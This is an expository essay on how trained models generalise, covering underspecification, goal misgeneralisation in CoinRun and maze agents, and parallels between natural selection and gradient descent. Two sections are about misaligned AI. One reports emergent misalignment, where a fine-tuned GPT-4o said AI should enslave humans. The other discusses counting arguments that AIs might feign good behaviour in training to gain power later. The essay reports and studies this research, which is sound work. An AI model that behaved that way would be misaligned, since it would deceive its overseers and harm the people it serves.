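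Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem in image recognition. Researchers had proposed many training methods meant to work in new domains, such as cartoons after training on photographs. But papers often didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, and some might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets, giving each the same number of attempts, and trained 45,900 networks. They chose between networks in three ways: by validation on the training domains, by performance on a held-out training domain, and by an "oracle" that used data from the test domain. The oracle isn't a fair way to choose, but it indicates how well the available networks could do.

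The baseline was ordinary training on the pooled examples. It was compared with methods including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Coloured MNIST is a dataset much like the digits example. All scores measure accuracy in the unseen domain.

| How the network was chosen | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
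|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training domain | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the models were selected. With modern networks and careful tuning, ordinary training also outperformed all the published results it was compared with. The other methods might have improved on the same datasets with further work, so these results don't prove that they are useless.

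For IRM on Coloured MNIST, the same search produced networks that did far better in the new domain than the ones ordinary validation picked after training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same kind of mismatch within training runs, where checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test domain. It attributes this to misleading correlations that the validation data share with the training data.

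The 2020 comparison covered image classifiers, but developers of language-model agents face a similar problem. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the 3B agent trained in TextCraft gained 59 points there and got slightly worse in other environments, while the one trained on SearchQA gained 18 points there and almost 5 in other environments. The comparison is rough because some environments leave more room for improvement than others, but a developer who looked only at gains in the training environment would prefer the TextCraft agent, which transferred worse.

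Validation on held-out environments may be more useful now than in 2020. With only a few domains, leaving one out removes much of the variety from training. Zeng and colleagues could set aside 50 environments and still have 350 for training. A developer could use scores on held-out environments to choose between models, but this would favour the right model only if people later use it in similar environments.

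## Why equal training scores can hide different behaviour in new environments

In the coloured-digits example, ordinary validation picked the wrong network, but the two networks had different scores. Networks that will behave differently in new environments often have the same score, so a developer can't use validation to choose between them. The bracket networks had the same score but behaved differently because Li and colleagues had designed the training data to fit two rules. This also happens with data that nobody designed that way.

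### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same sentence pairs. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. On new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

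The second test used sentences built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this shortcut, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor." The table shows the accuracy on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%, and a copy that always used the shortcut would score 0%.

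| Type of pair | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence read as an active one | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small random details determine which one it reaches. Later work supports part of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and co-workers compared the copies that did relatively well on such pairs with those that relied on the shortcut, and found that the two groups lay in separate basins of the loss.

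But training can't have been equally likely to reach each minimum, because the average copy did much worse than guessing on swapped sentences, and all 100 copies failed on passives. Training favoured the shortcut, and the random details affected how strongly each copy relied on it.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in new environments.

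An underspecified problem differs from one where a misleading feature really does improve the score. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, and a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score as well as any other. Training could produce that model, but the score does not make this more likely.

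The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early cases grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$ per day, so early data can determine only that difference. If the rate is 0.2, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits the early cases as well as $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in gradient descent.

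They then trained large networks repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Scores varied much less under some other changes, such as brightening the images, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

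Similar differences appeared in models meant for practical use. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. When 100 versions of BERT scored how similar two sentences were, their agreement with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90, but some versions reflected stereotypes about which jobs women do much more than others. The correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

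D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behaviour that matters in use. This helps only if someone thinks of the right test, and most changes are harder to anticipate than a new camera.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes, but an agent that does so can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

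An agent can still pick up a coin by accident if the coin lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it continued to the right after passing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that separates it from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of what an agent does in the new environment. One is that it is trying to maximise some reward $R$, and the other is that it follows an arbitrary rule with no goal. For a sequence of actions $\tau$, the first explanation gives the probability

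$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta$ is a prior over rewards. If this is higher than the probability under the second explanation, but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid, an agent that walked efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck after a change of starting point had a probability of 7%. The calculation is impractical in realistic environments, because nobody knows how to write down a suitable prior over goals.

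An agent can do well in training without learning exactly the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game that rewarded them for opening chests with keys. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Either choice counts as a mistake only if someone has specified whether shape or colour was meant to matter.

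Even describing the learned goal can be difficult. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic, whose estimates had guided its training, had learned to value the wall.

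Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. But placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze was harder, because the cheese had to vary over a fairly large region before agents stopped relying on its usual position.

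### The cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues studied this kind of failure in an environment small enough that they could calculate every policy's score exactly. A mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid whose outer squares are walls, which leaves 11 by 11 open squares and 14,520 possible placements of the mouse and the cheese. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese after $T$ steps earns $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so shorter routes earn more.

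The cheese is in a random place in a share $\alpha$ of the training episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the network stayed at one policy for a long time and then changed quickly to another. The table gives the average LLC estimates from 25 runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
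|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | takes a short route to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The first-stage policy works surprisingly well when the cheese is in the corner, even without information about where the mouse or the cheese is. The walls keep the mouse on the grid, so it always reaches the corner eventually, though it wastes moves bumping into them. Each later policy uses more information and has a higher LLC, and regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) fell sharply at each change of policy.

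The stages depended on the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, wasted moves reduced the reward less, and the network stayed longer in the first stage. When $\alpha$ was also 0.6 or 0.7, it skipped the second stage and went directly to looking for the cheese.

To explain the order, Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. The posterior can therefore put more probability on a simpler policy with higher regret until $n/\log n$ exceeds the gap in LLC divided by the gap in regret, where $n$ is now the number of episodes. The second and third policies differ by about 200 in LLC. If their regrets differed by 0.05, the posterior would put more probability on the corner-seeker until about 43,000 episodes.

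A mouse that takes the best route to the corner loses reward only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the gap in regret is proportional to $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$ would delay the switch to about 91,000 episodes if the LLCs stayed the same. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no gap, so going to the corner is an optimal policy, and the posterior gives it more weight than the more complex cheese-seeking policy however many episodes there are. Networks trained only on corner levels do learn to go to the corner, and they keep going there when the cheese is elsewhere.

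These episode counts are not predictions. In supervised learning, the loss is a log probability, which fixes how much each example counts. Rewards do not fix this, so Elliott and colleagues had to choose a conversion, and a different choice would change the episode counts. Their theorem also requires a technical condition that they have proved for the best policies but not for those at earlier stages.

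More importantly, nobody has proved that SGD follows the posterior, either here or in supervised learning, so Elliott and colleagues treat the theory as a source of predictions to test. The experiment confirmed two of them, that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each step. These results are encouraging but have other possible explanations. Networks may simply learn policies faster when they use less information, as Gibson and colleagues' transformers first learned whichever circuit formed sooner. The LLC also fell gradually during the last stage while the policy hardly changed, so the LLC partly measures how the network carries out a policy.

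### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average, so training that stops within 0.02 of that average could produce such an agent. If distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often.

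They propose judging a policy by the distribution of levels where it does worst:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. A corner-seeker has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so it does badly by this standard even if those levels are very rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this standard is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on every distribution over the levels considered.

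Searching for training levels with high regret is better than searching for levels with low scores. If a wall completely blocks the cheese, every policy scores zero, and training on that level teaches nothing. A search for low scores would still pick that level, but a search for high regret would not, because regret is zero when no policy could do better.

In practice, the training program keeps a collection of levels where the agent's regret seems high and often reuses them. A more advanced method also creates new levels by making small changes to these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in three mazes. Ordinary training worked only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of levels in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced method, when given the exact regret,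 worked well in every maze even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The exact regret is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the best possible score. The practical versions instead used the best score the agent had ever achieved on the level. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well on the distinguishing levels, so its best score there was low and its estimated regret was misleadingly small. With these estimates, the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

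The methods can't return to distinguishing levels if none exist at the start, but training still succeeded when the edits could create them. All this assumes that the reward is also correct in the unusual levels. If the designers never thought about cheese outside the corner, their reward may be wrong there, and training on those levels would then teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

### When the general solution is the harmful one

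The BERT copies and the CoinRun agents learned rules that were too closely tied to their training data. Language models can also generalise further than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and co-workers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

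The effect depended on what the examples implied about the model's intentions. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a security class, the model didn't become harmful elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and co-workers asked why models trained on data such as bad medical advice don't just learn to give bad medical advice. A model can fit that data in at least two ways. It can give bad advice only about medicine, or it can become harmful in general. Ordinary training produced the generally harmful model. To get the narrow one, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

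They found that the general solution was more efficient, because it achieved a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model. It was also more robust to random disturbances. In Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, efficiency favours a rule that works on new sums. Here it favoured behaviour that nobody wanted, so a preference for general solutions isn't always good.

The earlier training probably matters a lot. The general solution changed the model in a direction that also had more influence on its predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that the model had already learned a broad distinction between harmful and harmless behaviour. A small network with random weights would not start with that distinction. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current alignment methods also work by changing the data or feedback a model trains on. The same uncertainty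 about how far the result will generalise can therefore apply to these methods.

### The counting argument

Some people generalise from cases like these to argue that training a powerful AI system will probably give it an unintended goal. They reason that a vast number of possible goals would lead such a system to behave well in training, and only a few are the ones its developers intended. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a version of this argument in which systems behave well in training in order to gain power later.

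The first part is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The probability of an unintended goal is

$$P(\text{unintended}) = \sum_{g\ \text{unintended}} P(g\mid \text{training})$$

and the number of terms in this sum doesn't determine its size. For the single neuron with three training examples, "always 0" was one of only two functions that fitted, but it had 12 of the 13 fitting parameter settings.

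Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise at all. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. They argue that generalisation depends on how likely training is to reach each solution.

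This is a good objection to counting every goal equally, though not every supporter of the argument does that. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the large number of such goals is only a reason to take them seriously until there is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions then get more weight, so the argument no longer implies that networks will fail on new examples. It could still imply that networks will learn unintended goals, if enough of those are simple.

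The comparison with ordinary generalisation also has a weakness. Networks usually succeed on new draws from the training distribution, but an agent with the wrong goal succeeds there too. The CoinRun agents would do well on new levels with the coin at the end, so their success on those levels doesn't show whether they learned to pursue the coin. If simplicity does give some goals more weight, it may favour the wrong ones, as it did with the corner-seeking mouse.

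The experiments support Belrose and Pope's claim that training does not pick at random from a huge number of acceptable goals. If it did, you would expect each run to produce a different one. But Langosco and colleagues got the same kind of misgeneralisation with several random seeds, and Soligo, Turner and co-workers' models reached the same general solution from different harmful datasets. Somebody who understood what training tends to produce might have predicted these unintended outcomes and changed the data in time.

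The BERT copies all failed on passives but varied greatly on swapped sentences. Training many copies and testing them, as McCoy and colleagues did, is the most direct way to estimate how likely each solution is, though each additional copy of a very large model is expensive to train.

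## How natural selection and gradient descent make their changes

Gradient descent changed each of the hundred copies of BERT separately, and McCoy and colleagues compared them only after training, so the copies never competed with each other. Natural selection, by contrast, acts on variants that live side by side, and those that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists describe this with two standard equations, one with the form of Bayes's rule and the other resembling a step of gradient descent.

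### The replicator equation and Bayes's rule

Suppose a share $s_i$ of a population belongs to type $i$, and each member of that type leaves $f_i$ offspring on average. The number $f_i$ is the type's fitness, and $\bar f$ is the mean fitness of the whole population. The replicator equation gives the type's share of the next generation:

$$s_i^{\text{new}}=s_i\times\frac{f_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=s_1f_1+s_2f_2+\cdots$$

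Bayes's rule for hypotheses $H_i$ and evidence $E$ is

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)},\qquad P(E)=\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k)$$

The current share corresponds to the prior, fitness to the likelihood, mean fitness to the marginal likelihood and the new share to the posterior. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) reports that Harper and Shalizi noticed this independently in 2009.

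For example, suppose 1% of the bacteria in a dish resist an antibiotic, and a resistant bacterium leaves four times as many descendants per generation as an ordinary one. The odds of picking a resistant bacterium start at 1 to 99 and quadruple each generation. After four generations they are 256 to 99, so about 72% of the bacteria are resistant. A hypothesis with a prior of 1% also reaches about 72% after four observations that are each four times as probable if it is true as if it is false. Fitness, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, but only relative fitness affects the shares. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment, which cancels out.

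This makes natural selection, in its simplest form, a case of the Bayesian weighting that theorists use as a proxy for SGD. But *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayes's rule as only a special case of the replicator equation. This is because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe its rivals. For example, a rare colour may protect a moth only while predators are looking for the common one.

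Iacovacci points out that the match also requires an infinite population and no mutation. Both equations only reweight types that are already present, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. A Bayesian prior can cover every setting of a network's weights from the start, but a real population contains only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. The solutions evolution finds therefore depend heavily on which variants arise, which the replicator equation doesn't describe.

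### Lande's equation and the gradient step

Lande's equation describes how the average values of traits, such as height or wing length, change in one generation:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W(\bar z)$$

Here $\bar z$ lists the trait averages and $\bar W$ is mean fitness. The gradient, called the selection gradient, measures how much the log of mean fitness would rise if each average increased slightly. $G$ is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure each trait's heritable variation, and the others measure how much the same genes affect two traits together.

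Suppose genes that lengthen a bird's wings tend to shorten its legs. Wing length has a genetic variance of 0.4, leg length has 0.5, and the covariance is −0.3. If the selection gradient is 0.5 for wings and 0.1 for legs, the changes are

$$0.4\times0.5-0.3\times0.1=0.17,\qquad -0.3\times0.5+0.5\times0.1=-0.10$$

The legs get shorter even though selection favours longer ones, because selection on the wings affects leg length more than selection on the legs does. Biologists see such reversals. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits often fail to evolve as predicted, or evolve in the opposite direction, because of correlations with unmeasured traits.

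A gradient descent step is $\Delta w=-\eta\nabla\ell(w)$, and its terms line up with Lande's.

| | Lande's equation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the average of each trait in a population | each weight of one network |
| Direction of improvement | up the slope of log mean fitness | down the slope of the loss |
| What multiplies the slope | the genetic covariances $G$ | the step size $\eta$ |
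| Where the multiplier comes from | mutation, mating and past selection | the developer's choice |

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives Lande's equation from the covariance between fitness and traits. As the population's traits cluster more tightly around their average, the slope of fitness against traits across the population approaches the gradient at a single point, as in ordinary training.

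The two updates can fail in the same way. In *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, Ridenhour (2026) studies a single trait near a fitness peak. If the genetic variance times the curvature of log mean fitness is below 1, the trait's average approaches the peak smoothly. If the product is between 1 and 2, the average overshoots but still converges, and if it is above 2, the average moves further from the peak each generation. Gradient descent also overshoots or diverges when its step size is too large. In the earlier example with two weights and the training input (1, 2), the curvature is 5, so any step size above 0.4 makes training diverge.

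A shared mathematical form doesn't imply that natural selection and gradient descent produce the same results, though. Frank's law also covers Newton's method, Bayesian updating and many other procedures, and he describes it as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. Lande's equation holds only approximately in nature. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the standard one-trait version relies strongly on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe.

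### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysing a very simple evolutionary method that mutates the weights of a single network. The method adds a random number from a bell curve of width $\sigma$ to each weight. It always keeps the mutated network if the loss $U$ has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, where $\Delta U$ is the rise in loss and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is.

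Mutations are equally likely to point uphill and downhill, but the test rejects some of the uphill ones. The average movement is therefore downhill. For very small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues proved that the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U(w)+\text{noise}$$

This is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$ plus random noise. If the test rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the movement still follows the gradient on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

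They checked the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, they averaged the weights from 100 mutation runs and got essentially the network that gradient descent produced. The two no longer matched when the mutations were larger.

Whitelam and colleagues match gradient descent to an average over runs, which doesn't justify their inference that the two methods will produce networks that generalise equally well. In the earlier example, any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit the only training example. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2), but one mutating network could end near (3, 1) and another near (−1, 3). The two mutating networks' weights average (1, 2), as the theorem requires, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict about 3 and about −1, while gradient descent predicts 1.

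The noise also matters in the long run. With a finite $\beta$, the mutating network eventually visits each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta U(w)}$. If $U$ is the average loss and $\beta$ is the number of examples, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior. A network that mutated for long enough would therefore favour regions that fit the data well and have a large volume, as the volume hypothesis claims SGD does, though this could take an extremely long time for a large network. Gradient descent without noise has no such tendency.

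For natural selection to behave like this method, several conditions would have to hold.

| Condition | What happens in nature |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome and never changes | It also depends on competitors, predators and climate |
| The genome is a list of continuous numbers | DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters |
| Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction | Some have large effects, and some kinds are much more common |
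| One mutant at a time competes with its parent | Many variants compete at once |
| Offspring copy a single parent | Many species mix the genes of two parents |

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Whitelam and colleagues, for example, allow a different mutation size for each weight. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic derive a similar limit in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. Grimmer says they base it on a model from population genetics. He objects that the acceptance rule in the 2020 paper comes from statistical physics, so biologists can learn little from the result. He proves that SGD can exactly simulate an asexual population if you add noise of a particular form, set by the mutation rate and by changes in the population's variance. The noise from ordinary training batches need not have that form, and his proof doesn't cover sexual reproduction.

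### Directed steps and blind ones

Each gradient step follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whereas mutations arise, to a first approximation, without regard to whether they will help. Half of all small random steps in a network's weights would raise the loss, and the rest would typically lower it much less than a gradient step of the same length. In $N$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt N$, so with a million weights, a random step that lowers the loss typically does so by only about a thousandth as much.

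If the method that Whitelam and colleagues analysed keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss, each attempt moves a million-weight network about $0.4\sigma$ downhill on average and about $700\sigma$ in random directions. The downhill movement adds up while the random movement partly cancels, but even if the slope stayed the same, it would take about three million attempts for the downhill movement to exceed the net random movement.

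A population can approximate the gradient better by pooling information. Averaging 10,000 random changes, weighted by how much each one helped, raises the cosine between the result and the gradient to about 0.1. Evolution strategies train networks in roughly this way.

Blind variation is slower than gradient descent and reaches different solutions. Mutation moves freely in directions that don't affect the loss, so in the two-weight example it would gradually erase the preference for small weights. An evolved network may therefore lack a bias that helps gradient-trained networks generalise, unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, replaces it.

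### Fine adjustments and discrete mutations

Training can change a weight by almost any amount, however small. A mutation is a discrete change that replaces, inserts, removes or copies DNA. Evolution can still tune a trait finely when hundreds of genes each affect it a little, and Lande's equation relies on this. But a trait that depends on one gene can only take the values that the gene's variants provide.

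A large mutation can jump straight to a distant solution, but small gradient steps have to pass through everything in between. This may be why none of the training runs by Chen and colleagues moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon fitted better. The difference depends on step size, though. In an example with two fitness peaks, Ridenhour shows that Lande's equation with a large enough $G$ carries the population's average across the valley in one generation, and a large training step could do the same.

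### One network or a population

An ordinary training run has one network at a time, and where it moves next depends on the slope at its current position. A population covers many positions at once, so its average position moves according to fitness across a whole area. This affects which peaks the population tends to move towards.

Suppose one kind of organism leaves ten offspring, but every mutant among them dies. Another leaves eight, and only a fifth of its mutants die. If 10% of offspring are mutants, the first kind has 9 survivors and the second 7.84. If 50% are mutants, the first has 5 and the second 7.2. A high mutation rate can therefore favour the kind that leaves fewer offspring but tolerates mutation better. Grimmer recounts that Wilke and co-workers observed this effect in 2001 in populations of self-copying computer programs, and called it the survival of the flattest. Bayesian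 inference similarly favours solutions that occupy a lot of volume. SGD may have a similar bias because of the noise from its batches, but in the population the effect follows directly from counting survivors.

Chance also affects which variants spread. In a small population, a harmful variant can become common through genetic drift, when its carriers happen to have more offspring. Sewall Wright argued in the 1930s that drift lets small, isolated groups cross valleys of low fitness and reach higher peaks. R. A. Fisher thought selection in large populations mattered much more. Grimmer also reports criticism of Wright's theory, including that populations in nature are rarely divided in the way it requires. Drift also limits how precise selection can be. In a population of a thousand, an advantage of one part in ten thousand is too small for selection to act on reliably, whereas gradient descent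 responds to slopes much smaller than that.

Sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations every generation, a process called recombination. It lets useful mutations from different individuals come together in one descendant. It also breaks up combinations that work well, so genes that help alongside many different genes spread more than genes that help only alongside one rare gene. This should favour parts that work in many contexts. Plain SGD has nothing like recombination, although dropout, a training method that switches off random units, puts a similar pressure on the parts of a network.

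Genes can also spread even when they harm the organism. In mice, a block of genes called the t haplotype impairs sperm that lack it, so a male carrying one copy passes it to far more than half of his offspring. Weights in a network don't compete to be copied, so training doesn't favour weights that interfere with others in this way.

### Feedback from an example or from a lifetime

When a language model trains on a passage of a thousand words, training calculates an error for each word the model predicts and how each weight contributed to it. An animal's life, by contrast, affects the next generation's genes mainly through how many offspring it leaves. That single number combines the effects of all the animal's decisions with a lot of luck, so a useful mutation may need many generations to stand out.

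An animal's learning is also lost when it dies. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a generation of animals that together perform many billions of learning steps and then die, while differences in reproduction shift the balance of traits slightly. Humans pass on some of what they learn through teaching and writing, but not through their genes. A network keeps the result of every update until later training overwrites it, so it can store far more detail about its environment.

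Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because a whole episode may end in a single reward. But it still calculates how to make each rewarded action more likely, and an episode can be much shorter than a lifetime.

### Changing the learner or what it has learned

Gradient descent changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. In animals with brains, evolution changes the genome, which builds a brain that then learns. In the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) argues that natural selection therefore corresponds to choosing a network's architecture, starting weights and learning rule. Gradient descent would then correspond to learning within a brain.

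Steven Byrnes, replying there, largely agrees, but notes that another school of thought, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning a smaller role. The comparison also depends on the organism. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) compares the genome with a network's weights, and an organism's traits with the activity of the network's units. This fits a bacterium better than a person, because a bacterium has no brain to train and its genes determine its behaviour more directly.

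The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections. The genome can't specify each connection, so it has to rely on general rules for growth and learning. This limit on memorising is much tighter than the limit on most networks. Gibson and colleagues' transformers also appeared to generalise indefinitely when they had no room to store all their training tasks.

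Some trained networks, such as AdA and language models, blur the distinction because they can learn a new task without changing their weights. Training these networks has produced a learner, as evolution does, and their weights play a part similar to the genome's. But the weights also store a great deal of specific knowledge, which animals mostly store in their brains rather than their genomes.

### Whether every intermediate step has to help

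People sometimes argue that evolution can build something complicated only if each small change is useful, while gradient descent can change many weights at once and so build an algorithm that is useless until it is finished. If so, training could produce algorithms that evolution can't.

Iacovacci describes natural selection as retaining mutations that don't reduce fitness, so a harmless mutation can survive until another makes it useful. In small populations, even a harmful mutation can spread by genetic drift.

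The second half leaves out that gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect at the network's current settings. Suppose the earlier network, which outputs $w_1w_2x$, should output $x$, and both weights are zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent changes neither. But a mutation that changes both weights to 0.1 at once lowers the loss on the input 1 from 0.5 to 0.49, so selection would favour it.

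Networks seldom get stuck like this because their weights start at random values rather than exactly zero. If both weights start at 0.1, each is already slightly useful because of the other, and gradient descent increases both. A large network starts with very many such slightly useful combinations, and training can strengthen many of them at once, even when each helps too little for natural selection to act on. This weaker version of the claim seems right to me.

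In grokking, the general algorithm for modular addition formed over thousands of epochs while test accuracy stayed low. Each step could still have helped, because gradient descent doesn't use test accuracy. On Varma and colleagues' account, strengthening the general circuit lowered the combined training loss and weight penalty well before it improved the answers to new sums. In real training, noise, large step sizes and momentum, which carries earlier movement forward, can also cause steps that don't help immediately. These are exceptions to the rule that each step must help, much as drift is in evolution.

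### Whether lifetime fitness selects for generality

A mutation spreads only if it helps many individuals over whole lifetimes, in varied situations. Gradient descent computes each update from one small batch of examples and applies it without testing whether it helps on others. Some people conclude that evolution selects for general abilities while gradient descent accumulates narrow ones.

This is true of a single update but not necessarily of the sum of many updates. Suppose a thousand examples each push a shared weight up by 0.001, and each also pushes up a private weight that affects only that example. After one pass through the data, the shared weight has risen by 1 and each private weight by 0.001. The shared rule dominates because every example strengthens it. If that rule removes the errors, the private weights stop growing.

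Weights that fit only individual examples become a problem when no shared rule exists, as with Zhang and colleagues' random labels, or when the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, as in grokking. Training repeatedly on the same examples makes this worse. The claim is partly right, because evolution has much less opportunity to memorise in this way. A mutation that helps one animal on one afternoon has almost no effect on the population.

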